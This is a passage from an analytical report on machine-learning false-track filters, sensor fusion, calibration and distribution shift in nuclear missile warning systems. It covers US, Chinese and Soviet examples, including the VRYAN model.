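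If the 6,500 events and the ratio of 1,200 to one describe the same data, about five events a month are real. If a filter removed, for example, 80 per cent of the false tracks, about 1,300 a month would remain, or 240 for each real event. The crew would get a new track about every half hour instead of every seven minutes.

But five real events a month looks low. Around 2016, Colonel Kerri Mellor of the Air Force put the total at over 300 missile events in a typical year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is about 25 a month. She also counted over 10,000 "events of interest" a year, far fewer than 6,500 a month, so the categories clearly differ. The arithmetic changes quite a lot with the assumption:

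| Assumption | Real events a month | False per real now | After an 80% cut | After a 70% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Space Force figures describe one stream | 5 | 1,200 | 240 | 360 |
| 6,500 events a month, of which 25 are real | 25 | 259 | 52 | 78 |

Filtering may also reduce crews' work by less than 80 per cent. A filter removes the easiest false tracks first, such as a hot spot that never moves, and crews presumably dismiss those fastest too. The remaining tracks look more like missiles and are the most likely to start a false warning, so false warnings could fall by much less than false tracks do.

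The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations between January and March 2025. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that it did. Space Systems Command reported that an SBIRS programme had achieved operational acceptance on 25 April 2025, but that programme supplied mobile ground stations rather than the filter.

### How much a clean test proves

In a test on 100,000 tracks, the filter discarded no real ones. This is weaker evidence than the size of the test suggests, because only real tracks could be wrongly discarded. If the test set had the natural mix of 1,200 false tracks to one real one, it contained about 83 real tracks.

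Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation, called the *rule of three*. Suppose the filter wrongly discards a real event with probability *p*. The chance that it discards none out of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No failure in *n* trials therefore leaves a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. With 83 real events, the bound is 3.6 per cent.

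| Real events among 100,000 tracks | Where that number would come from | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 1,200 false tracks per real one | 3.6% |
| 385 | 259 false tracks per real one | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | Developers added archived launches until a tenth of the tracks were real | 0.03% |

All three rows are illustrations, because the Space Force has not published the mix. The miss rates are upper bounds, so the true rate could be zero, but the data in the first row would not rule out a filter that discards two of the roughly 65 real events in a year. The developers would need 3,000 real events to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent. The satellites would take 46 years to collect that many at roughly 65 a year, or ten years at Mellor's rate.

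Even these bounds assume that the real events in the test were independent of each other and typical of future ones. Repeated tests of one missile from one site look much alike, so developers learn less from 83 of them than from 83 varied launches. If the developers chose the threshold after seeing how the real tracks scored, they could also have set it just below the lowest score, which would guarantee zero misses. A fair test uses tracks that played no part in training the filter or setting its threshold. The announcement does not say whether this test did.

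Some tracks in the archive may also be mislabelled. The crews and analysts of the time presumably decided which tracks were real or false in most cases. If they dismissed a faint but genuine launch, the archive would list it as false, and the test would count its removal as a success.

With a miss rate of 3.6 per cent, the United States would still detect a large attack if the misses were independent, because the filter would pass nearly all of the missile tracks. The danger is greater with a single missile, or when one cause, which could be a new type of missile, affects every missile in the attack. Hruby and Miller (2021) note in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that developers may have to supplement real launch data with simulations for newer missiles. A filter that missed none of the older launches might still miss these.

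### Hiding a track or labelling it

The consequences of a miss depend on what happens to a track after it gets a low score, and public accounts do not fully agree on this. Sodders writes of reducing the "false events presented to operators", and McCorvey wanted to minimise what operators have to read. Both suggest that the filter hides most of the tracks it rejects. But John Stengel, the Northrop Grumman director responsible for the work, said in an interview carried by Defense News that the software marks a doubtful track as probably not a missile and still shows it to the operator, who decides.

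If the filter hides a real launch, operators cannot correct the error, but if it only labels the launch as doubtful, they miss the attack only if they agree with the label. If the filter's miss rate is *m* and operators accept a share *a* of its mistakes, the combined miss rate is *m* when the filter hides tracks and *m* × *a* when it labels them. With the illustrative bound of 3.6 per cent and operators who catch half of the mistakes, labelling would reduce the rate to 1.8 per cent.

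The benefit of labelling disappears if operators stop checking the rejected tracks. At that bound and with the natural mix, only about one rejected track in 27,000 would be real, so an operator could check them for months without finding a mistake. The software's error rate alone cannot show how operators would behave after thousands of correct labels, so that question needs research on operators.

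Labelling costs time, though perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose a crew needs a minute for an ordinary track and ten seconds for one with a label. These times are invented, but they show the scale:

| Treatment of rejected tracks | Hours of checking a month |
|---|---|
| No filter | 108 |
| Filter labels them | 36 |
| Filter hides them | 22 |

Under these assumptions, labelling tracks saves more than four-fifths as much time as hiding them. That seems a good trade-off for a system that must not miss a real launch. It would seem worse if checking a labelled track took nearly as long as checking any other.

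The two accounts may also be compatible. A filter could use two thresholds, hiding tracks that score below the lower one and labeling those that score between the two. It could save every hidden track for a second crew to sample later, which would reveal misses, though only after the event. It could also rescore a track as new images arrive, since a rocket's motion is barely distinctive after only a few seconds of observation. The Space Force has not said whether its filter does any of this.

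The choice is still open in newer projects. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to identify space and missile threats. It wanted "confidence-scored alerts" that would work whether an analyst made each decision, a human only supervised, or the process was automated (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). Such a score is more useful to a crew than a label alone, provided that about nine in ten tracks scored at 90 per cent are missiles.

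### FORGE and the growth of false tracks

The Space Force has publicly accepted other warning software that, according to its developer, uses AI. FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) is the ground system that processes data from SBIRS and is meant to serve the next generation of satellites too. Space Operations Command reported that the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley Space Force Base, Colorado, accepted the second FORGE delivery on 23 September 2025. It added new software for processing satellite data to hardware the squadron had accepted in April 2024.

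SciTec (2025), the company that wrote the processing software, says it has put AI and machine learning "throughout the stack". It claims the software makes the system dramatically more sensitive, so crews can detect stealthier threats sooner and track them longer. The Space Force's claims are more modest. Space Systems Command cites improved sensor processing, extended tracking and faster detection, and Space Operations Command expects more accuracy at a faster pace. Neither command mentions machine learning in its announcement, and nobody has published a detection rate or a false-track rate for FORGE.

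SciTec won the work through a 12-month prototype competition and then a nine-month contest over the software for individual sensors. The Space Force may therefore have comparative results that it has not released. SciTec's parent company later announced that FORGE had begun receiving data from a wide-field satellite launched in 2022, according to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*. The plan in 2023 was to insert the false-track filter into the ground system then in use, and it is unclear whether the filter became part of FORGE.

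Stengel said, "As sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get." Faint fires and reflections usually far outnumber bright ones. A filter that removes 80 per cent of false tracks lets one in five through, so if the number of false tracks grew fivefold, the crew would see as many as it did before the filter was added. With Northrop Grumman's lower figure of 70 per cent, slightly more than a threefold increase would have the same effect.

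Moving sensors closer to the Earth has a similar effect. In the modelled constellation, the signal from a civilian jet's engine is weaker than the sensor noise when seen from geosynchronous orbit, so the satellite almost never detects it. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* gives a 900-fold improvement in signal for a satellite in low orbit. The same jet's signal would then be about 700 times the noise, and the software would have to recognise the jet as an aircraft.

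The Space Force is making both changes. Northrop Grumman's *NGC Boosts Missile Warning with Next Gen Polar Infrared Sensor Delivery* (2026) describes a sensor that will watch the Northern Hemisphere for faint heat from ballistic and hypersonic missiles. A separate network in low orbit had 42 of its planned 154 satellites in May 2026, though some carry communications equipment instead of warning sensors. According to The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, an internal review of that programme found software integration problems and a high probability that serious defects would be discovered only in orbit. A filter trained on SBIRS archives would need examples from each new sensor, which developers can't collect until the satellites are flying.

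## Combining satellite and radar data

A track that passes the satellite filter still relies on one type of sensor, so the next check is whether a radar detects the same object. Agreement between the two is strong evidence if they fail for different reasons, but it adds little if one fault can affect both. Software that merges their data can expose errors that would be hard to spot in either sensor alone, but it can also introduce errors that affect the data from both.

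### What a second report is worth

Each report of an attack multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. For two independent reports,

odds after both reports = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂.

The reports are independent if an error by one sensor makes an error by the other no more likely. (Strictly, each sensor's report must be unrelated to the other's both when there is an attack and when there is none.)

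In an example with invented figures, the odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000 before any report arrives. Each sensor always detects a real attack, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. A report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.01, or 100, and the first one raises the odds to 1 to 100. A second, independent report makes the odds even, so the probability of an attack is 50 per cent.

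If the second report only repeats the first, the odds stay at 1 to 100. A 2011 US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, which may since have been replaced, includes a safeguard against counting the same report twice (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). Under it, each report travels over a fast line and also over a slower one built to survive an attack. Software at the receiving centre deletes the second copy before anyone can process it as a new event.

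Partial overlap is much harder to spot than a copy. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's errors have a cause that fools both sensors at once. The probability that both err is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011.

If the two sensors' errors were independent, the probability that both give a false alarm at once would be 0.0001. Here the errors are correlated, so when the first sensor gives a false alarm, there is an 11 per cent chance that the second does too. The second report therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 9 instead of 100. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 10,000 to about 925, and the probability of an attack is about 8 per cent. Software that assumes independence would still display 50 per cent.

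| Share of errors in common | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 5,050 | 34% |
| 10% | 925 | 8% |
| 50% | 199 | 2% |
| All | 100 | 1% |

Even a very small overlap in the sensors' errors accounts for most of the cases where both err, because independent sensors would hardly ever err together. Better filters on the individual sensors therefore help little. If a filter removed 80 per cent of the errors that each sensor makes on its own but left the shared ones, the probability in the 10 per cent row would rise only from 8 to 9 per cent.

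### Why different physics helps

Two infrared satellites viewing an area from different angles can locate a missile in three dimensions and help prevent some false detections. The instruction required two satellites to cover the whole area in this way for its highest readiness rating in theatre warning (warning of shorter-range missiles to forces overseas). Arms Control Wonk (2008) describes a satellite image in which clouds near the edge of the Earth looked unusually bright because the sun, the Earth and the satellite had almost exactly lined up. A second satellite in another position would probably not have recorded the same glare. But both satellites would detect a large fire, because it gives off heat in all directions.

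Extra radars also help against random noise. *A Block-Sparse Bayesian Learning Algorithm with Dictionary Parameter Estimation* (2025) reports a simulation in which the average number of false alarms over 1,000 runs fell as the researchers added radars, so they could lower the detection threshold to find fainter objects. Noise presumably affects each simulated radar separately, whereas a rocket body falling out of orbit would return an echo to every real radar that had it in view.

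A satellite and a radar share fewer natural causes of error than two satellites or two radars do, but they still share some. Both would correctly detect a harmless launch, such as the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, and both detections could be mistaken for signs of an attack. Combining sensors that work on different physical principles also gives no protection against a fault in the equipment that carries both sensors' reports, and it protects less against an adversary who tries to deceive both than against natural errors.

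### Raw data, tracks and verdicts

*Artificial Intelligence Applications to and Implications for Nuclear Security*, a Sandia National Laboratories presentation (Evans, 2024), describes a fusion system in which sensors produce data, processors extract features, and algorithms turn the features into labels. Evans contrasts rules written by experts with rules learned by software. A hand-written rule might report a radioactive shipment only if a camera detects an object and another instrument detects radiation. A learned system finds its own relationship between the two readings and gives a decision with an uncertainty estimate, but it is harder to check. Evans lists verification and validation among the added difficulties of fusion.

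Software that fuses *raw data* combines the measurements before either sensor has produced a detection. The main gain is sensitivity, because two signals that are each too faint to pass a threshold may be strong enough together. However, the crew no longer has separate satellite and radar results to compare. If the combined model raises an alarm, they may not be able to tell whether both sensors contributed or one strong signal caused the alarm.

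In missile warning, raw-data fusion seems better suited to several infrared satellites than to a satellite and a radar, because the missile's engine may have stopped burning before the radar gets its first echo.

With *track fusion*, each sensor's software forms its own track, and other software decides whether two tracks belong to the same object. This could correct the display Marsh described, in which one launch appeared as two missiles. A simple test compares the distance between the two predicted positions with their uncertainties:

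*d*² = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²).

If the satellite's prediction is uncertain by 40 km and the radar's by 5 km, tracks 30 km apart give a *d*² of about 0.6 and could easily be the same missile. Tracks 200 km apart give a *d*² of about 25 and are almost certainly not the same missile.

Wrongly matching two tracks can do more harm than leaving them separate. Suppose a satellite has picked up a reflection while a radar is following a piece of debris, and the two false tracks happen to fit. The software would merge them into one missile, apparently confirmed by two types of sensor. Merging also makes a position look more precise. Two independent tracks, each uncertain by 10 km, combine into one that is uncertain by about 7 km. If the second track was derived from the first, the software would still display 7 km, although the real uncertainty was 10 km.

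In *verdict fusion*, each sensor's software separately decides whether there is a missile, perhaps with a score, and a rule then combines the answers. Its advantage is that disagreements stay visible. For example, the satellite may report an attack while the radar detects nothing. If the radar would detect 90 per cent of attacks, the lack of a detection has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, which takes the odds in the example from 1 to 100 back down to roughly 1 to 1,000. A crew that receives only a combined score could not tell a sharp disagreement from two inconclusive readings.

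Separate verdicts preserve independence better than the other methods, but only if the verdicts really were separate before the rule combined them.

### How two sensors come to share errors

Shared training data can cause the infrared and radar models to make the same mistakes. Developers need examples of real missiles, and they may train both models on the same test launches or simulations. Both could then misclassify a missile unlike those examples. If analysts labeled a radar track as real because a satellite had reported a launch at the time, the radar model also learns partly to reproduce the satellite's reports, including the mistaken ones.

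Shared software can also cause the same error to appear in several places, a problem that long predates machine learning. The multiplexer that failed in 1980 served several command posts, so a second screen showing missiles was not independent evidence. After the alarm of 3 June, engineers added a program to recognise the error. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, the program did not immediately identify the error when it recurred three days later.

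In the satellite system that Hayes describes, one ground station in Colorado, with backups elsewhere, processed the infrared data for both strategic and theatre warning. Hayes points out that a fault there could affect both. Officers who saw the same launch in both streams might think each report confirmed the other, though both came from the same satellites and processing.

Sensors also become linked when one is used to point another, which is called *cueing*. In Fox News' *New missile defense tech destroys incoming nukes faster* (2019), a Pentagon official describes a satellite detecting something that looks like a launch, after which "we start turning on radar". Cueing is useful because a radar that concentrates on a small patch of sky can find a missile sooner. It does not make the sensors less independent if the radar keeps its usual detection threshold. But engineers may lower the threshold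 in the cued area, since a missile seems more likely there. If the radar's error rate there rose from 1 to 5 per cent, its likelihood ratio would fall from 100 to 20. The probability of an attack after both reports would be 17 per cent, but software still using the old ratio would display 50 per cent.

Statisticians can correct for dependence between sensors if they know enough about it. According to *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018), earlier rules for combining correlated decisions needed some prior information about how the sensors behave together. *Fusing Censored Dependent Data for Distributed Detection* (2015) simulated two sensors whose readings were moderately correlated when a signal was present. Two methods that modelled the correlation outperformed one that assumed independence.

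Missile warning has little data of the kind these corrections need. By the rule of three, 3,000 occasions without a double error would show only that the double-error rate was below about 0.1 per cent, which is ten times the rate in the example if the errors were independent. Developers would need about 30,000 such occasions, all in conditions resembling a future crisis, to lower the bound to 0.01 per cent.

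### What open research has measured

Saltini and colleagues expect AI fusion to cut false positives, but they offer no measurements to support this. Most measured results come from other fields, such as the detection of small drones.

*Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026) compares two ways of combining visible and infrared images of drones. Early fusion combines the images before a single detector processes them, while late fusion runs a separate detector on each image and merges the results. Early fusion found 83 per cent of the drones and late fusion found 77 per cent. Early fusion also had the higher average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds targets while avoiding false detections, with 75.7 per cent against 72 per cent.

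The reduction in false alarms was much smaller. The study also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of targets found with the share of detections that are correct. Its averages imply that about 27 per cent of early fusion's detections were false, compared with about 29 per cent of late fusion's, though these figures are approximate because averages do not combine exactly. Most of early fusion's benefit seems to have come from finding more drones. This benefit is a reason to expect engineers to prefer early fusion, although it leaves no separate results to compare.

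A field test in *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025) gives a clearer example of how sensors can compensate for each other's weaknesses. The researchers tracked a drone with a radar and with receivers that picked up radio signals. The radar became less accurate beyond about 800 metres, and the receivers were most accurate on the part of the flight where the radar had its largest errors. The radar also filled gaps when the receivers lost the drone. But the test measured errors in position, so it does not show whether fusion would have reduced false alarms.

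Fusion can also create false detections. *RADLER* (2025) combined radar data from city streets with a three-dimensional city model. Simply adding the two together produced "ghost targets" throughout the output, probably because the city model had too much influence on the detector. Joining the data in separate channels was more reliable. Because the city model was background knowledge rather than a live sensor, the experiment is a rough parallel for a warning system that combines sensor data with intelligence.

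None of these experiments combined warning satellites with missile-tracking radars. They used small targets at short range, with plenty of real targets available for training. They also did not measure how often two sensors make the same mistake, the figure that matters most in the odds calculation. Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for a fused nuclear warning system, with or without machine learning.

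### The Pentagon's synthesis engine

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) requested software that would combine satellite and radar data with a much wider range of sources and issue confidence-scored alerts. DIU's solicitation for the project, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, lists live video, satellite imagery, radar and sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports as inputs. The software must deliver results within seconds to operators and to other machines that automate parts of command and control. Companies had until 24 September to respond.

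The solicitation does not mention nuclear weapons, and Peck describes the project in terms of missile defence, where operators must allocate scarce interceptors. The solicitation is therefore evidence of how the Pentagon wants to fuse missile data, but only indirect evidence about nuclear warning.

DIU required outputs to include three features that would help crews check an alert: transparent reasoning, a confidence score and *data provenance*, a record of where each piece of information came from. With good provenance, an operator could notice that two apparent confirmations came from the same satellite. But DIU did not ask for a separate verdict from each type of sensor, or for confidence scores that allow for shared errors.

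This omission matters more when the software also uses intelligence reports. An analyst might write a report based only on the satellite's detection, and the software might then count the report as a second source. The score would rise without any new evidence. Reports written in a crisis could also affect how the software interprets an ambiguous track, much as the city model affected the radar detector in *RADLER*.

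A test would reveal a badly wrong score only if it included enough shared errors. DIU requires companies to document their training and test data so that the government can evaluate the software. It lists a demonstrated ability to validate performance on representative operational cases as a "differentiator", which presumably helps a bid but is not required.

### China's two types of sensor

China can probably use large ground radars to corroborate alerts from its infrared warning satellites. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) reports that China probably added two of these satellites in 2024 and early 2025. The satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The Pentagon thinks China is working towards an *early warning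 counterstrike*, its term for a Chinese form of launch on warning.

Richter and Tom (2026) judge that China probably does not require both sensors to agree. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, their study for the Jamestown Foundation, draws on Chinese military textbooks, technical papers and press articles.

Richter and Tom's most direct evidence concerns the fusion of sensor data. Researchers associated with the Korla missile test complex designed a system to combine data from several sensors and recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Other researchers with links to China's armed forces used AI-assisted models to combine features measured by several sensors into a single output. Richter and Tom argue that fused results can make it harder to trace a detection back to a particular type of sensor. Under time pressure, operators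 might rely on a fused result that is reported with high confidence instead of waiting for two systems to give the same result. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to distinguish real alarms from false ones and leave more time for decisions.

Evidence of China's priorities also comes from the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook that stresses rapid response and barely mentions false alarms. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about false negatives. More recently, a research director in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

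A 2021 article in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. Chinese engineers have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and one group proposed combining several scans of the area where a tracked object should appear next. Most of the proposed remedies are technical. Richter and Tom found few proposals for rules that would sacrifice speed to reduce the risk, and they suggest that China prefers to solve the problem with better technology.

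Richter and Tom say a high-confidence judgement is difficult, and they acknowledge that China could fuse data and still have a two-sensor rule. In their summary they write that China "likely lacks" such safeguards, but in their conclusion they say only that it does not seem to be pursuing robust ones as a strategic priority. The evidence supports the weaker claim better. Engineers publish papers about detection methods, but a rule about when to believe a warning would more likely appear in a classified instruction. Strategic Command did not release the 2011 American instruction that Hayes analysed until 2018, after a freedom of information request, and then only with parts removed. The lack of a published Chinese rule is therefore weak evidence that no rule exists.

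Richter and Tom name three things that would make a two-sensor rule more likely. One is evidence that operators use fused data only as advice, not as the basis for nuclear use. Another is separate AI assessments for each type of sensor, which they call "dual algorithms". The third is more discussion of false alarms among China's leaders. They found few signs of any of these.

### Keeping one confirming path separate

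A warning system can use fusion and still keep an independent check if data from one sensor type also reaches the crew by a path that bypasses the fused model. The radar, for example, could have its own processing software and crew display. If that software used machine learning, developers would train it without labels from the satellites. The radar would also keep its normal threshold when a satellite cued it. Crews could use the fused model to decide where to look and when to take early precautions, but NORAD would not report high confidence until the separate path had confirmed the attack.

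In June 1980, the Strategic Air Command could check the false missile counts against data directly from the sensors. Later that month, according to a document in the National Security Archive's collection, the Joint Chiefs of Staff barred commanders from raising readiness or moving forces because of generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. The same rule could apply to the output of a fusion model.

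The separate path reduces sensitivity. If each sensor independently detected 95 per cent of attacks, both would detect only about 90 per cent, so a strict two-sensor rule would leave more real attacks unconfirmed. It also loses the main benefit of raw-data fusion, because a weak radar signal could not count as confirmation just because the satellite had one too. Coverage also has gaps. Under the 2011 instruction, a type of sensor could have the top rating while covering only 75 per cent of its assigned area.

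Waiting for radar confirmation also delays the warning. A fused model might display high confidence within two minutes of launch using only several infrared satellites, while the crew had to wait several more minutes for the radar. For a missile launched from a submarine, that wait could use up nearly all the time the president has. American commanders already make the opposite choice for theatre warning. Hayes explains that they adopted what the military calls "assured" warning, which accepts more false reports in exchange for speed because shorter-range missiles arrive so soon. Forces that receive a false theatre warning may take shelter unnecessarily, which does much less harm than a mistaken launch.

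Hypersonic missiles make it harder to confirm a satellite warning with radar. The Mitchell Institute (2022) warns that American ground radars cannot track low-flying hypersonic missiles early enough to provide warning. The lack of a radar detection would then be weak evidence that no such missile was coming, and requiring radar confirmation could delay the warning until it was useless. More infrared satellites could help track the missile, but they would rely on the same physics as the first detection. American satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions would provide a very different kind of confirmation, but only after a warhead had exploded.

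## Events the system was never trained on, and the limits of testing

Machine-learning filters and fusion models learn from recordings of past events, and nobody has a recording of a nuclear missile attack. Engineers can measure how a model responds to test launches, fires and sunlight, but they have to extrapolate to judge how it would respond to an attack, a new missile, a new sensor or an unfamiliar kind of war.

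### How rules and learned models fail

Older warning software follows rules that programmers wrote, such as "report a missile if the object accelerates upwards for a minute". Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that nuclear forces have used such automation for decades. It is reliable in predictable settings but often performs poorly in situations its programmers did not foresee. Hruby and Miller call this *brittle failure* and apply the term to learned systems too. A rule-based program fails when it has no rule for the case, and a learned system fails when its training data contained nothing similar.

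Given enough data, a learned model usually covers many more conditions than a set of rules, but its gaps are harder to find in advance. A reviewer can read the rules and look for a case that none covers, and programmers can decide what happens when no rule applies, such as passing the track to the crew. A learned classifier gives every track a score, however strange. Hruby and Miller note that engineers can list the numbers inside a neural network but may never establish why training produced them.

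A model may also learn a pattern that has nothing to do with missiles. If most real launches in an archive came from a few test ranges, a filter could learn to rely on location and do badly at detecting a launch from a mobile launcher in a forest.

The score formula given earlier shows how a model can be wrong with high confidence. Suppose a filter uses only one feature, upward acceleration *x*, in multiples of gravity. In its invented training data, false tracks have values near 0 and missiles have values near 2, and training produces the score

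*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(4*x* − 4)).

| Upward acceleration | What the training data contained there | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fires and reflections | 1.8% |
| 1 | Almost nothing | 50% |
| 2 | Missiles | 98.2% |
| 5 | Nothing | 99.99999% |

The score is highest for an object unlike anything in the training data, because that object lies furthest from the boundary between the two familiar groups. The opposite error is just as easy, since a weapon that gained speed without climbing would have a value near 0 and get the same low score as a brush fire. A real filter uses dozens of features, which makes this particular mistake less likely, but the score still measures distance from a boundary, not how much of the training data resembles the object.

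Horowitz and colleagues concluded in 2019 that machine learning was too immature to use in nuclear operations without human control, and they doubted that cautious government bureaucracies would adopt it early. In 2022 the Space Force chose its machine-learning filter for false tracks, although the filter only advises a crew. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Scharre and Michael Depp said that the Pentagon was still giving AI for nuclear operations lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

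### New missiles, new sensors and new wars

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Even a modest shift can hurt performance. For example, some of the infrared detectors that Pang and colleagues tested did much worse on images from an unfamiliar dataset. The researchers could measure the drop because they had the correct answers for the new images, but a warning crew would not have those answers.

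Developers can simulate a new missile's infrared signature by using ordinary physics to model how its engine burns, and they can check the result once the missile is tested. Simulating an attack requires many more assumptions. Developers have to decide how many missiles the enemy fires, from where, in what order, and what else is happening at the time. A model trained on the simulation learns those decisions along with the physics. If every simulated attack followed the same plan, the model might assign a low probability to a real attack that followed a different one.

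Hruby and Miller add that there is little data on failures of the warning system itself, so developers would have to simulate those as well. The American failures of 1979 and 1980 suggest how hard that is. In June 1980, a faulty chip turned zeros into twos, a fault that developers would have had to think of in advance to include in a simulation.

Most launches in a peacetime archive are single tests from known sites. In a large war, satellites would record many launches at once, along with burning targets, interceptors and debris. Developers now have some real examples of such crowded scenes from the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where Peck describes large numbers of missiles and drones in the air. But most of these weapons were shorter-range, and no country has used ICBMs in a nuclear attack.

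### Checking the confidence score

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of correct answers. Calibration can fail even when the missiles and sensors stay the same, because it depends on the base rate, the share of tracks that are real. Suppose developers calibrate a filter on a test set in which a tenth of the tracks are real, then use it where there are 1,200 false tracks for each real one. The odds that a track is real fall from 1:9 to 1:1,200, a factor of about 133. A score of 90 per cent means odds of 9:1 in the test set, but in use the correct odds would be about 0.07:1, a probability of 6 per cent.

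Engineers can correct this error if they know the new base rate. They know it quite well for test launches, but not for attacks during a crisis.

The remedy for unfamiliar inputs is a separate *novelty detector*. A simple version measures how far a track's features lie from those of the nearest training examples. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the crew sees the label "unfamiliar" instead of a score. This would catch the object with an acceleration of 5 in the table but miss the level-flying weapon, because the one feature the software measures is the same for that weapon as for a fire.

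The threshold brings back the usual trade-off. If the detector flagged 1 per cent of the Space Force's 6,500 monthly events, the crew would have 65 extra tracks to examine each month, about two a day. That seems manageable in peacetime, but in a war a large share of tracks could be unfamiliar, just when the crew had the least time to examine them. The crew also could not tell from the label whether the object was a missile.

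Pang and colleagues did not measure whether the detectors' confidence fell along with their accuracy. Nobody appears to have published calibration or novelty-detection results on missile-warning data.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants its synthesis engine to give high-confidence notifications about closely spaced objects even when the data are degraded, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026). Worse data should usually lower a calibrated confidence score, so a company that took the request literally could satisfy it by making the software overconfident.

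### Predicting an attack before launch: the Soviet RYAN programme

Some governments have wanted a warning before any missile is launched. Analysts can look for physical preparations, such as mobile launchers leaving their bases, and later check whether a launch followed. Inferring that a leader intends to start a nuclear war is much harder. Agahi notes that even when a missile is already in flight, AI may detect the launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. Before launch there is no missile to track, so a warning depends almost entirely on that context.

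The Soviet Union tried to make such predictions in the 1980s. In May 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, told senior KGB officers that the United States was preparing a secret nuclear attack. Soviet intelligence then began RYAN, named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* calls it the largest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history. RYAN combined reports from officers abroad with a computer model, usually called VRYAN. The KGB had created the model in 1979, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

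Much of what is public about the model comes from a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the National Archives has released in censored form. The model was designed to measure the "correlation of forces", a Soviet term for the overall balance of power, and to warn if Soviet strength fell dangerously low. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board as saying the model used more than 40,000 weighted elements, covering military, political and economic conditions. Over 200 KGB employees worked solely on entering new data.

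The model's output was an index of relative strength, with the United States fixed at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above and regarded 40 as critical. By 1984 the Soviet figure had dropped to 45.

To turn an index of strength into a probability of attack, the KGB relied on a theory that a weak Soviet Union would tempt the United States to strike first. No such attack had happened, so people presumably chose the 40,000 weights by judgement rather than estimating them from past cases, and no later event could show which weights were wrong. More data made the index more detailed but did not test the theory behind it.

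Reporting incentives made the inputs worse. KGB officers abroad had to monitor the people who would decide on an attack, the technical staff who would carry it out and their workplaces. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Headquarters took the reports as evidence and asked for more. According to East German documents described by Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, the KGB also received funding for 300 new positions to watch for an attack, and officers in those positions had little to show for their work if they found nothing.

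Many of the indicators would also have appeared without an attack. In a telegram of February 1983, the KGB reasoned that the West would probably disguise its preparations as an exercise, which made ordinary exercises suspicious. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated the release of nuclear weapons. Such an exercise can set off many indicators at once. Suppose ten indicators are each twice as probable before an attack as at other times. Their combined likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, if they are independent, but only 2 if a single exercise produced all ten.

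Soviet estimates of the likelihood of an attack peaked between 1982 and 1984, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. An article in the CIA's collection argues that Soviet leaders wanted RYAN less for retaliation than as strategic warning, so that they could strike new American missile sites first. The danger was that a false prediction could lead them to start a war. A false radar warning might also lead to a mistaken retaliation, but leaders could wait for explosions before responding. They could not wait that long to act on a prediction without losing the chance to strike first.

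Historians disagree about how close this came to happening. Some rank Able Archer with the Cuban missile crisis, while others find much less danger in the records. It is also unclear how much the computer model contributed. The advisory board wrote that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on it during the war scare. But Andropov had announced the American threat before the stations abroad began reporting, and Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, shows that the KGB already thought the balance of power was turning against it. The number the model produced may mostly have reflected what its owners already believed.

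VRYAN used hand-set weights, so it is weak evidence of how accurate modern machine learning would be. A learned model could find useful patterns in troop movements or communications that the KGB's analysts missed. But it would still have no examples of the event it was supposed to predict, and any incentives that shaped the reports it learned from would also shape its predictions.

### American interest in "left of launch"

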